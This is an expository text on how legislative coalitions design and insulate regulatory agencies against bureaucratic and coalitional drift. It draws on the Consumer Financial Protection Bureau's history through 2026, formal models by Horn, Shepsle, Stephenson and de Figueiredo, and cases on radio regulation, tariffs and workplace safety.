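The funding arrangement protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from Congress. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the position with a board and put the bureau's funding under annual appropriations. They had enough votes to block a nominee but not to change the law. President Obama installed Richard Cordray during a Senate break in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him in 2013. House Republicans had no annual funding bill in which to cut the bureau's budget, and Cordray ran it for almost six years.

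Individual rules had less protection than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau itself. In 2017 the bureau issued a rule barring banks from using arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class actions. According to a Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*, Congress took the rare step of cancelling the rule that autumn. The vice president had to break a tie in the Senate, so the repeal would have failed under the ordinary 60-vote threshold.

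Cordray resigned that November, some months before the end of his term. President Trump put his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, who had called the bureau a joke, in charge. The bureau's creators had arranged for its money to come from the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress could not withhold it, but the director still had to request it. For one quarter Mulvaney requested nothing and ran the bureau on its reserves.

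In June 2020, the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from removal by five votes to four. Seila Law, a Californian law firm under investigation by the bureau, had argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts held that the president must be free to dismiss an official who runs an agency alone and wields significant executive power. Shane explains that the majority left two exceptions, for multi-member bodies without substantial executive power and for lesser officials with limited duties. The majority also treated the novelty of the bureau's structure as a reason against the protection, since only a few agencies had ever had a single head who was protected from removal.

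Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a presidential power of removal, and that none of the earlier cases had depended on how many people led the agency. Shane thinks the dissent clearly had the better argument. Either way, the choice of a single director hurt the agency, because a five-member board could at least have claimed the first exception. But the Court later took up commissioners' protection too, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the FTC.

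The Court struck out only the removal protection and left the rest of the bureau intact, so a new president could replace the director at once. This first helped the bureau's supporters. On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden asked for the resignation of Kathy Kraninger, Trump's director, who had nearly three years of her term left. It helped the bureau's opponents four years later, when Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, within two weeks of returning to office. With removal protection, Trump's appointee could have run the bureau for most of Biden's presidency, and Biden's appointee for much of Trump's second term.

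A payday lenders' association also challenged the constitutionality of the funding. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law", and the association argued that a standing claim on the Federal Reserve did not qualify. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed it in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified public source for stated purposes. That definition does not require Congress to vote on the money every year.

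### The attempts to shrink the bureau in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the bureau's acting head. He told the staff to stop nearly all their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Sixteen months later Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity spent undoing its earlier work. Professional staff and funding that could withstand legal challenge did little to protect the bureau from a head who wanted neither.

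Some of the other devices did slow the administration down. According to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), the government tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the employees, and in March 2025 a federal district judge temporarily barred mass firings. The employees' union and consumer groups, which had brought the case, could point to a statute that requires the bureau to do particular things, such as collect consumers' complaints and run an office for members of the armed forces. The bureau could hardly do these things without staff. The detailed statute and the staff's resistance thus gave the courts something to enforce.

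The administration proposed a smaller layoff plan in March 2026. Reuters reported that it would cut about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put the cut at around half of the remaining employees. In June the appeals court refused to let the plan take effect immediately and sent it to the district judge for review. Such court orders can save jobs, but judges cannot easily make an unwilling director open investigations or write rules.

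The bureau has kept its source of money, but with a much lower ceiling. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on its funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses, through a Republican budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. That autumn the administration argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money, because the statute refers to the Federal Reserve's "earnings" and the central bank had been running at a loss. Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported in September that a federal judge had found the attempt to cut off the bureau's funding unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two others had ruled similarly.

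The protections against Congress generally worked better than those against the president. Opponents in Congress took seven years after the bureau's creation to cancel a major rule and fifteen to cut the funding cap, and both times they had to use an exception to the 60-vote threshold. The protection against presidents depended almost entirely on the director's security in office, and once the Court removed that, a new president could stop most of the bureau's work within days.

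The bureau's legal survival still matters because a future president could appoint a sympathetic director and restart the work without asking Congress for a new agency. Republicans evidently see this too. When Vought appeared before a House committee in July 2026, members asked him how to limit the bureau's authority permanently. Berry's *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power* (2026) describes a consensus among Republicans at the hearing that administrative rollbacks were not enough. Vought said the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to restrict its money and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

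Vought made the calculation that Moe attributed to winning groups when he asked Congress to restrict his own agency. He could already stop the bureau from acting, and a statute would stop his successors from restarting it. One possible successor was Brian Johnson, a senior official at the bureau in Trump's first term, whom Trump had chosen as permanent director in June. In early December 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026) was still urging senators to confirm him. Johnson, too, would serve only as long as a president wanted him.

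## The tradeoff between bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

The president's power to dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will helped the bureau's creators under Biden and hurt them under Trump. Murray Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described this general problem in their 1989 paper *Administrative Process and Organizational Form as Legislative Responses to Agency Costs*. It was published alongside an article by McCubbins and colleagues that explained how procedures hold an agency to the enacting coalition's bargain. Horn and Shepsle replied that the coalition also has to protect its bargain from later coalitions.

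The title of Shepsle's 1992 comment, *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency*, names two ways policy can move away from the enacting coalition's wishes. Officials cause the first, and a different coalition taking power causes the second. The new coalition can repeal the law, but MacDonald and McGrath (2019) note in *A Race for the Regs* that it may be easier to use oversight and the budget to make the agency apply the same law differently.

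Measures against bureaucratic drift tend to make coalitional drift worse, and vice versa. The powers that a governing coalition uses to control an agency, such as dismissing its head or cutting its budget, pass to the next government. If the coalition removes these powers, its opponents cannot use them to redirect the agency later, but the coalition also cannot use them when the agency's staff depart from its policy.

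Legislators often treat controlling agencies in advance and controlling them after the fact as substitutes. Gersen cites evidence that American state legislatures with the power to veto agency rules write less detailed statutes. Less detailed statutes save legislators effort and leave experts free to use their judgement. But the next majority inherits the veto and is less constrained by the statute.

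### A two-period example

For illustration, suppose the enacting coalition wants policy at 0 and its opponents want it at 1. The coalition's loss in each period is the square of the distance between policy and 0. The coalition governs in the first period, and its opponents govern in the second with probability p.

A responsive agency follows whoever governs. The coalition therefore loses nothing in the first period. In the second period it loses 1 if its opponents have won and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss over both periods is p, the probability that the opponents win.

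An insulated agency stays at its own preferred point, d, whoever governs. The coalition loses d² in each period, or 2d² in total, so it is better off insulating the agency when p is greater than 2d². If d is 0.3, the coalition should insulate the agency once its chance of losing power exceeds 0.18. If d is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If d is above about 0.71, 2d² is more than 1, and even a coalition certain to lose power should not insulate the agency.

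On the same scale, the river regulator's zealots are 0.4 away from the coalition, because they aimed at 16 milligrams per litre when the coalition wanted 20 and its opponents wanted 30. The coalition does better by insulating them if its chance of losing power is above 0.32.

The coalition may not know what an insulated staff will want. If it expects them to aim at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, its expected loss is again 0.18. Unpredictable staff can therefore be as bad for the coalition as staff with a known bias, which is another reason to hire the professionals Moe had in mind.

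### Partial insulation

Few real agencies are wholly responsive or wholly insulated. Suppose d and p are both 0.5, so that each of these two designs has an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose also that the coalition can build an agency whose policy falls halfway between what its staff want and what the government of the day wants. Policy is then 0.25 while the coalition governs and 0.75 under its opponents. The expected loss is still 0.5, the same as under either extreme.

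A little insulation is worthwhile even when the staff are far from the coalition. If d is 0.8, complete insulation is never worthwhile, but giving the staff's wishes a weight of one tenth still reduces the expected loss slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, when the opponents have an even chance of winning. Because the loss is the square of the miss, the small misses this causes under a friendly government add very little to the expected loss, while making a large miss under the opponents slightly smaller reduces it by more.

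This result depends heavily on how strongly the coalition dislikes large misses. If its loss were the distance from 0, as in the earlier river examples, it would insulate an agency with d at 0.3 only when p was above 0.6, instead of 0.18. With that loss, a halfway design would also do no better than the better of the two extremes. A coalition that especially dislikes large misses should therefore insulate its agency at a much lower probability of defeat than one that cares only about the average miss.

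Stephenson (2008) argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that partial insulation can benefit voters too. Most lawyers and political scientists had assumed that an insulated agency must be less responsive to majorities. Insulation can help because presidents are usually to the left or right of the median voter, even if they are close to that voter on average. Suppose the median voter wants a policy of 0 and presidents are equally likely to want 1 or −1. An agency that obeys the president always misses the voter's preference by 1. Now suppose the agency's staff want 1 and its policy falls halfway between their preference and the president's. Policy is then 1 when the president wants 1, and 0 when the president wants −1. The voter's average squared loss falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the staff are as extreme as any president.

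Stephenson adds that the best degree of insulation is lower where officials are more biased or where voters' wishes change more over time. An enacting coalition would have less reason to reduce insulation in the second case, because it may want protection most when voters have turned against its policy.

### Writing the policy into the statute

In the example, a statute that fixed policy at 0 would seem to prevent both kinds of drift. McCubbins and colleagues agreed that this is the best solution when the coalition can say exactly what it wants done. But the same rule can have different effects as the world changes.

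Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, model this with an equation in which the outcome equals the policy plus the state of the world. The state of the world is 0 in the first period, then moves up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability. (They also call the resulting change in outcomes "drift", although nobody's preferences need to change.) If the amount is 0.5 and Congress cannot agree to amend the statute, a policy fixed at 0 gives the coalition a loss of 0.25 in the second period. An insulated agency with d at 0.3 can adjust to the change, so the coalition's loss is only 0.18 over both periods.

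Callander and Krehbiel's main finding is that legislators who cannot agree on a new policy may still agree to delegate it. Legislators on both sides dislike large swings in outcomes, and an agency free to respond to events can reduce them. Congress has trouble doing this itself because a Senate minority can usually block changes to a statute. The supermajority rule therefore makes an independent agency more attractive, even to a coalition that does not fear its opponents.

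### Procedures that favour the original beneficiaries

McCubbins and colleagues had their own reason for thinking politicians need controls in place before an agency acts, and it applies even if nobody loses an election. In one example, three legislators dealing with air pollution disagree about how strict to be and how far to favour established plants over new ones. One runs the committee and is the only one who can propose a bill, and the other two vote on it.

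The committee legislator needs one more vote, so she proposes the bill she likes best among those that one colleague prefers to existing policy. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the new existing policy. She may now be able to win the other colleague's vote with a smaller concession, which would leave the first colleague out of the new deal. The committee legislator herself may end up worse off than under the original bill. Although all three can see what the agency did and their preferences have not changed, no vote will restore the original bargain. McCubbins and colleagues note that the result is less clear-cut if the legislators and the agency deal with each other repeatedly.

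McCubbins and colleagues took their practical example from the Clean Air Act. In 1972 a federal judge held that the act required the Environmental Protection Agency to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already cleaner than national standards demanded. They argued that the coalition behind the 1970 version of the law had not anticipated this ruling and could not undo it, because some of those whose consent it needed now preferred the new policy. In 1976 Senator Frank Moss of Utah, a state with many national parks, tried to remove the requirement from a pending bill until a commission had studied it. President Ford supported Moss, but the Senate rejected his proposal 63 to 31.

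That vote fits the argument, but it does not isolate bureaucratic or judicial drift well, because the Senate's membership had changed between the passage of the 1970 law and 1976. Some of the coalition's difficulty may have come from this turnover, which is the problem Horn and Shepsle raised.

McCubbins and colleagues' remedy was to stack the deck with procedures that preserve the favoured groups' influence after the legislators who helped them have left office. For example, the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between a proposed rule and the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences. In the two-period example, such procedures would keep an insulated agency close to 0, so the coalition could protect it from future politicians without much bureaucratic drift.

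Part of this remedy fails when the opponents take office. Suppose the factories' allies win, and the river regulator publishes a draft limit that is far too lenient for the clean-water coalition. Anglers and swimmers complain to the legislators in charge, who support the draft. Fire-alarm oversight helps the original beneficiaries only if the politicians who receive the complaints are on their side. The part of the remedy that courts enforce, such as a duty to consider certain evidence or to prove that a product is dangerous before banning it, survives a change of government.

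McCubbins and colleagues were not very worried about policy changing because the favoured groups change their minds or disappear. They reasoned that politicians' preferences reflect those of their constituents, so the old policy would be obsolete. This is plausible when a coalition's supporters have lost interest, but it does not apply when they still want the same policy and have lost an election.

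Critics also doubted that procedures can be aimed so accurately. Glen Robinson, another commentator on the 1989 article, thought the model too general to show how procedures could favour particular political interventions. According to Gersen's summary, Hill and Brazier argued that the method works only if the coalition gives clear guidance, designs the procedures to last and can count on courts to enforce them. Gersen adds that the favoured groups may not want the same things as the legislators who favoured them, in which case they would have no reason to complain when the agency gives them more than the legislators wanted.

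The evidence is mixed at best. In a 1998 study, Steven Balla tested the idea on a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. The federal agency that ran Medicare responded more to comments from doctors who expected their fees to fall than to comments from those the reform was meant to help. This may be because anyone can comment, and people with the most to lose may do so more effectively.

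### Fixing the agency's jurisdiction

In *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992), the law professor Jonathan Macey proposed that structure can do more than procedure to shape an agency's later decisions. He argued that legislators influence those decisions when they choose which industries the agency will regulate. Spiller and Ferejohn (1992), in *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures*, report his prediction that an agency will serve one interest group alone if that group dominated the original lawmaking. If several groups fought over the law, legislators have reason to create an agency that deals with several industries.

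The choice matters because an agency depends on the people it deals with regularly. A regulator of one industry gets most of its information and complaints from that industry, whichever party is in power. A new government can appoint a new head, but the agency will still deal with the same firms and consultants. This keeps the agency's policy close to what the original beneficiaries want without giving current or future politicians any special power over it.

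A single-industry agency works much better for a coalition that wants to protect the industry than for one that wants to restrain it. A regulator responsible only for paper mills on a river would hear mainly from paper mills. A coalition that wants clean water would do better with an agency that regulates many industries, so that no single one supplies most of its information. But such an agency has more opponents and can neglect the river while it attends to something else.

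Jurisdiction also fixes the clientele only as long as the industry stays the same. If new kinds of firm enter the market, or an old industry splits into rivals with different interests, an agency designed to hear from one set of interests will hear from several. Legislators can try to anticipate these changes, but that requires the guesswork about the future that they had hoped to avoid by choosing the structure.

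### Finishing the rules before power changes hands

Under the ally principle, Congress should give an agency more discretion when the president belongs to the majority party in Congress. But unified government eventually ends, and whoever governs next inherits that discretion.

MacDonald and McGrath argue that such coalitions deal with both bureaucratic and coalitional drift by setting deadlines. Congress delegates the rule to friendly officials, requires them to issue it quickly, and monitors them while they write it. By the time the coalition's opponents take power, the rule is final and slow to undo.

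In the two-period example, suppose the agency issues a rule at 0 in the first period and the opponents, if they win, reverse it with probability q. The coalition's expected loss is then p times q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.25, the loss is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary responsive agency and 0.18 for an insulated one with d at 0.3. The deadline is the better choice as long as q is below 0.36.

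MacDonald and McGrath studied laws passed between 1995 and 2014 and found that Congress was more likely under unified government to set deadlines for agency rules. Agencies also completed rules faster under unified government between 1997 and 2014, and deadlines sped them up further. We would expect this pattern if coalitions hurry because they fear losing power.

This evidence of that motive is inconclusive. Officials appointed by a friendly president probably like the law they carry out, and might have hurried anyway. Legislators may also want results to show voters before the next election, even if they expect to win it. A better test would be whether deadlines get shorter when the coalition has more reason to expect defeat.

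Gersen notes that unreasonable deadlines can also produce poor decisions, which courts or legislators later overturn. In the example, a hurried rule would raise q and might miss 0 in the first place. A deadline protects only policies that an agency can finish. The clean-water coalition can get its discharge limit published in time, but it cannot get the next ten years of inspections done in advance. If its opponents keep the limit but stop inspecting factories, the rule will do very little to protect the river.

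### Commitment

Horn's point that interest groups offer less for benefits that may not last is part of the wider theory in his *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995). In that theory, four factors reduce what a law is worth to its supporters: the time and effort of agreeing on it, the losses when officials do not do as intended (bureaucratic drift), the risk that later legislators will undo it (coalitional drift), and uncertainty about who will gain or pay.

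On this view, legislators look for the structure that minimizes their total loss from both kinds of drift, accepting more of one to avoid a larger amount of the other. A coalition should keep an agency close to politicians if it worries mainly about wayward officials, and accept more distance if its supporters worry mainly about the next government. This explains why agencies have different structures, but it is hard to test unless researchers can measure these losses independently of the structure legislators chose.

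Central bank independence can be explained in more than one way. Macey's theory, as Spiller and Ferejohn describe it, implies that central banks created when creditors were politically strong should be more independent, because creditors want low inflation. The standard economic explanation is credible commitment, which Stephenson also mentions as a reason to insulate some utility regulators. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise after workers and firms have signed contracts based on it, because a burst of inflation can temporarily raise employment. Workers and firms know this, so they will not believe the promise unless someone else controls interest rates.

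A coalition that is certain to stay in power may still have reason to insulate an agency from political control, because doing so makes its promises more credible. For example, an electricity company deciding whether to build a power station needs prices high enough to recover its costs over thirty years. Once the station is built, the politicians who promised those prices can please voters by lowering them. The company may therefore build only if neither those politicians nor their opponents can control the regulator.

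## When rivals insulate their agencies and when they leave each other's alone

Real governments leave a good deal of their opponents' work alone, even when they have the votes to undo it, unlike the factories' allies in the examples so far, who always turn on the river regulator once they win office. In a 2001 working paper, de Figueiredo used two games to work out when governments will show this restraint. The version published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2002 reports the same four results. Moe's theory treats a future government mainly as a threat to the present one's agencies. In de Figueiredo's games it can also retaliate, which gives the present government a reason to leave its opponents' work alone.

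### The reciprocity game

Suppose the clean-water coalition (group A) has its river regulator and the factories' allies (group B) have an agency that makes cheap loans to manufacturers. Before each term, a lottery gives power to A with probability γ and to B with probability 1 − γ. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to overturn the other's.

In each term, a group receives a benefit of 1 when only its own programme is running, 0 when only the rival's is, and β when both are. β is below 1 because the rival's programme makes the group worse off. Benefits in the next term are worth δ times as much as benefits now, so a δ of 0.9 describes fairly patient groups.

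Each group leaves the rival's programme alone as long as the rival has always done the same. If the rival ever breaks this truce, the group overturns the rival's programme at every later opportunity. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. De Figueiredo uses it because it is the harshest believable punishment, so a truce that fails under grim trigger would fail under any milder threat.

Suppose A is in office and could abolish the loan agency. Let δ be 0.9 and the odds even. If A abolishes the agency, A receives 1 this term and 1 in about half of all later terms, which adds up to 5.5 after discounting. If A leaves it alone, A receives β every term, which adds up to 10β after discounting. A does at least as well by leaving the agency alone if β is at least 0.55.

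For any γ and δ, A will hold back if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ), and B will hold back if β is at least 1 − δγ. A truce requires both to hold back, so β must reach the larger of these two thresholds. If A wins 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.28 for B and 0.82 for A. A's is higher because A would still get its way in four terms out of five after a fight, so B's retaliation would hardly hurt it. For any δ, the threshold for a truce is lowest when the odds are even.

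Even odds help because each side spends enough time out of office to be punished, not because the outcome is unpredictable. In a footnote, de Figueiredo compares even odds with a strict rotation, in which both groups know when they will next lose power. The threshold under rotation is 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 in our example, slightly lower than the 0.55 under even odds, because a group that breaks the truce knows that it will be punished next term.

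At even odds the threshold for β is 1 − δ/2, which is always above one half, so a truce requires the two programmes together to be worth more than either would be alone. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no truce is possible in this version of the game. De Figueiredo gives several reasons why β might be high, including that programmes may work better when they last and that groups often care about different things, like legislators who trade projects in each other's districts.

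A truce is also possible on a single issue if both sides especially dislike policies far from their targets. In the river example, the coalition's target is 20 and the factories' allies want 30. If each side's loss is the square of the distance from its target, each side is equally likely to win, and δ is still 0.9, the coalition would accept any lasting level up to 26.7, and the factories' allies any level down to 23.3. A level between these figures can survive changes of government. If the coalition wins 80 percent of the time, the range narrows to between 21.5 and 24.2, closer to the coalition's target.

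De Figueiredo thought this game described parliamentary systems best, because laws there are easy to repeal. He also extended it to a country where a group must control several institutions at once to change policy. If there are three institutions and each group has an even, independent chance of winning each one, the threshold in his formula rises from 0.55 to about 0.65. Veto points protect an agency, but they also protect the group that broke the truce, because its opponents may wait years for enough power to retaliate.

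*Institutions and Political Restraint* (2023) reaches a similar result with a different repeated model, in which parties decide how far to change an existing policy. Cooperation can be easier with fewer checks and balances if informal norms are strict enough. Polarization makes the best available norms easier to uphold, because retaliation hurts more when the other side wants something very different, but it leaves people worse off overall.

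### The insulation game

In the second game, each group can also insulate its programme, but only during its first term in office. An insulated programme lasts forever but is worth only α times as much as an unprotected one, where α is below 1. If α is 0.8, insulation reduces the programme's value by a fifth. A group with an insulated programme receives α when that programme runs alone and αβ when the rival's is running too.

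To see who will accept this loss, let β be 0.5, keep δ at 0.9 and suppose A wins 80 percent of the time. B is now in office, and A has not insulated its regulator. If B leaves its loan agency unprotected, it receives 1 now and 1 in a fifth of later terms, for a discounted total of 2.8. If B insulates the agency, it receives α whenever it governs and half of α whenever A does, for a total of 6.4α. Insulation is worthwhile for B if α is above 0.44, so B would give up more than half of its agency's value to make it permanent.

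A would gain much less from insulation because it will govern most of the time anyway, and insulation would reduce what it receives in each term it governs. Even if B has insulated, A will do the same only if α is above 0.86.

De Figueiredo's exact condition for both groups to insulate is that α exceeds

(1 − δ + δγ)(1 − δ + βδ(1 − γ)) / [(1 − δ + δγ)(1 − δ) + βδ(2 − δ)(1 − γ)]

for A, and the same expression with γ and 1 − γ swapped for B. If the rival does not insulate, A will insulate when α exceeds (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + βδ(1 − γ)), and B when α exceeds (1 − δγ) / (1 − δγ + βδγ). Neither insulates if α is below both of these last two figures.

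With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that A governs | Neither insulates | Only B insulates | Both insulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | α below 0.71 | never | α above 0.59 |
| 0.8 | α below 0.44 | α from 0.44 to 0.86 | α above 0.86 |
| 0.95 | α below 0.25 | α from 0.25 to 0.97 | α above 0.97 |

As the groups' odds of governing become more even, the range in which only the weaker group insulates shrinks, and in this example it disappears. The range in which both insulate grows, as Moe would have expected. The range in which neither insulates also grows, because a group with an even chance of governing loses a lot when it cripples its own agency.

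At even odds, the ranges for "both" and "neither" overlap between 0.59 and 0.71. In the overlap, each group insulates its agency or leaves it open depending on which it expects the other to do. Once a rival's agency is permanent, holding office is worth β instead of 1, so the steady return from an insulated agency is relatively more attractive. Two countries with the same electoral odds and costs could therefore end up with very different bureaucracies.

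Insulation also undermines the truce. A group with a permanent agency can attack its rival's without fear of retaliation, and de Figueiredo concluded that rivals will never cooperate unless insulation reduces an agency's value too much. The loss needed to sustain a truce depends on how much the truce is worth to each side. Suppose the odds are even and β is 0.7, which is high enough for a truce. The truce then gives each side a total of 7. A group entering office for the first time could instead insulate its own agency and abolish its rival's unprotected one, for a total of 8.65α. That is better than the truce only if α is above about 0.81, so the truce can hold if insulation would reduce the agency's value by more than about a fifth.

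De Figueiredo concluded that weak groups' agencies perform worse because weak groups are the ones that insulate them. This may make the groups look incompetent and seem to justify their weakness. He also concluded that if groups create agencies in proportion to their time in office, strong groups will have created most agencies and left most of them uninsulated. In that case, political uncertainty could not explain why bureaucracy in general performs badly.

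The second conclusion rests on a doubtful premise. An industry that usually gets its way may not want many new agencies, while environmentalists or consumer groups that hold power briefly may create several in a few years. If so, groups with good reason to insulate their agencies could create a large share of all regulators.

### Even odds or a high chance of losing

How far these results count against Moe depends on what "political uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo defines it by how close γ is to one half, so uncertainty is greatest when A is as likely to win as to lose. Moe's term can also mean the prospect of losing power, which is greatest for A when γ is close to zero.

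The two meanings agree as A's chances fall from 80 percent to 50. They differ as its chances fall from 50 percent to 20, because the next election becomes easier to predict while A's prospects get worse. Moe's leading examples, environmentalists and consumer groups, belong in this second range because they had rarely held power and could not expect to keep it for long.

On the second meaning, Moe's claim holds. In the insulation game, a group will give up more for insulation as its prospects worsen, although there is a limit to what even a group facing near-certain defeat will give up, as in the two-period example. De Figueiredo says in a footnote that his results would then confirm the intuition behind Moe's theory. The second meaning also fits Moe's text better. In a 1990 passage that de Figueiredo quotes, a group seeks protection because "it knows its current political power may not last",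 which it can know without thinking it has even chances in the next election.

Later research has mostly used the second meaning. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) summarise earlier work as finding that coalitions constrain agencies with procedures when their electoral prospects are weak. The same idea appears in *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2000), where fiscal conservatives who fear losing power are the most likely sponsors of the item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a spending bill. But *Strategic Delegation*, an experiment with state legislators and their staff, notes that political scientists still disagree on how to define and measure electoral uncertainty.

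### What the games assume

A truce is possible in the reciprocity game but not guaranteed. Endless sabotage is also an equilibrium, because a group gains nothing by sparing a rival that will attack it anyway. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and de Figueiredo does not claim that his are the only ones. With a β of 0.6 and even odds, two patient rivals could leave each other alone, but we would need to know something about their history to say whether they will.

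Another assumption is that both groups see every breach. This is reasonable for a repeal, which happens in public, but less so for a river regulator that gradually carries out fewer inspections, since its head can blame a tight budget. If the clean-water coalition cannot tell whether the regulator is sabotaging the policy or just saving money, it may retaliate by mistake or fail to retaliate against a real breach, which makes the truce harder to maintain.

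The model has only two groups, and nothing they do changes γ. Moe's work on school employees suggests that an agency's staff can affect who wins elections. If so, abolishing a rival's agency might also improve a group's chances at the next election, which would make a truce harder to keep than the formula implies.

De Figueiredo says that the permanence of insulation matters less, because protection for a fixed number of terms gives similar results. He is more cautious about conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The appendix shows that in this version of the insulation game, the ranges in which both sides insulate and in which neither does need not be widest at even odds, and can shrink as the odds approach even.

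### Radio licences and tariffs

De Figueiredo used early radio regulation to show what a coalition does when it does not expect to lose. The United States had no broadcast radio stations at the start of 1919 and 564 by 1922. Courts then ruled that the existing law, written for ships' radio, did not let the Secretary of Commerce refuse a licence, so nobody could stop stations from interfering with one another. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the government to step in. Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, said the whole industry and country were "earnestly praying for more regulation".

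The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission with little instruction beyond serving the public interest. Congress considered having the full commission decide licence appeals, which would have limited any one member's influence. Instead, it gave each commissioner authority over one of five regional zones. This was faster, but it made it easier for a hostile president to redirect the commission through appointments. In 1934 Congress moved these powers to a new Federal Communications Commission. Broadcasters who had lost their licences asked for a broader right of appeal, but Congress kept the courts' role narrow.

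Dominant interests left these agencies a lot of discretion, as the insulation game predicts. But radio regulation is a weak test of the game, which is about rivals, because it had hardly any opponents. People who all want the same thing have no reason to restrict their agency, whoever is likely to win the next election. Congress also partly insulated the Radio Commission by putting it outside the executive departments and giving its five members fixed terms, with no more than three from one party.

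The parties were real rivals on tariffs. Republicans wanted high tariffs to protect American industry, and Democrats wanted lower ones. Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats did in five. Of the eight major tariff laws de Figueiredo lists between 1890 and 1934, all but one moved tariffs in the direction the governing party favoured. The exception was a reduction that Republicans passed in 1909.

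De Figueiredo attributes these swings to uneven odds of winning. Republicans expected to govern most of the time, so they had little to gain from a truce, and he suggests closer competition would have kept tariffs steadier. But elections already seem to have been competitive. Democrats won the House in eight of the ten elections from 1874 to 1892, and several presidential races in those years were extremely close. Republicans still raised tariffs in 1890, as soon as they had firm control of both chambers and the presidency, and Democrats cut them in 1894 after winning the same control. Perhaps β was too low for a truce at any odds, but then the case does not show that uneven odds caused the swings.

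The last episode fits the insulation game better. In 1934 the Democrats passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president cut tariffs through agreements with other countries. De Figueiredo follows Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Barry Weingast, who argued in 1997 that presidents of either party answer to a national electorate and so favour freer trade than Congress does. Democrats in Congress gave up much of their say over tariffs in exchange for cuts that could outlast their majority. Republicans, who had usually been the stronger party, had never insulated their tariffs and had raised them again when they returned to power.

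But the act gave presidents this power for only three years at a time, so a hostile Congress could remove the protection by letting the power lapse. Republicans had that chance in 1948, when they controlled both chambers, but they renewed the power for one year and added new restrictions. Neither game allows this middle course, because a group in office can only overturn its rival's programme or leave it alone.

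## How opponents weaken an agency they cannot block

In de Figueiredo's games, the group in office designs its agency alone. In Congress, that group usually has to accept the political compromise Moe described, because opponents who cannot block a bill can still delay it or make its passage uncertain.

Suppose the clean-water coalition would gain 10 from the bill for the river regulator and the factories would lose 10. The bill has a 60 percent chance of passing as written, and each side would lose 1 from another year of fighting. If they fight, the coalition can expect to gain 5 and the factories to lose 7. Both would therefore prefer a deal that creates a regulator between 50 and 70 percent as strong as the one in the bill. If the bill's chance of passing is only 40 percent, the range falls to between 30 and 50 percent.

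The coalition can make concessions on the agency's structure more easily than on its policy. Legislators who promised a cleaner river would find it hard to defend a looser pollution target, but few voters would notice a new appeals board.

The factories can ask Congress to divide the regulator's duties among several bodies. If a fine needs the cooperation of three bodies, and each independently cooperates 80 percent of the time, only about half of all fines will go through. A right of appeal helps even a factory that expects to lose, because the factory can delay buying a filter until the case ends. A duty to prove the benefits of each limit keeps the regulator from setting limits where the evidence is weak. Having political appointees run the agency may not help the factories today, but it lets a friendlier president choose the agency's leaders later.

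### The fight over workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the federal government power to set and enforce safety rules for most American workplaces. Three bodies carry it out. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Department of Labor, writes the rules and inspects workplaces. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in what is now the Department of Health and Human Services, does research. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, independent of both departments, hears employers' appeals.

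Moe used OSHA as one of his main cases. In his view, labour burdened the agency with devices meant to force it to act, and business imposed an "ingeniously fragmented set of bureaucratic arrangements" (quoted in Wikisum). The legislative history supports part of this account.

The winning side was less committed than Moe's theory would suggest. Charles Noble's history of OSHA, *Liberalism at Work*, describes most union leaders in the 1960s as indifferent to workplace hazards. A few activists in Washington pressed the issue and gained a powerful ally in I. W. Abel, the president of the Steelworkers, who needed to win back discontented members after a little-known challenger took more than 40 percent of the vote against him. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, made the issue its first priority only in 1970, when some bill was certain to pass.

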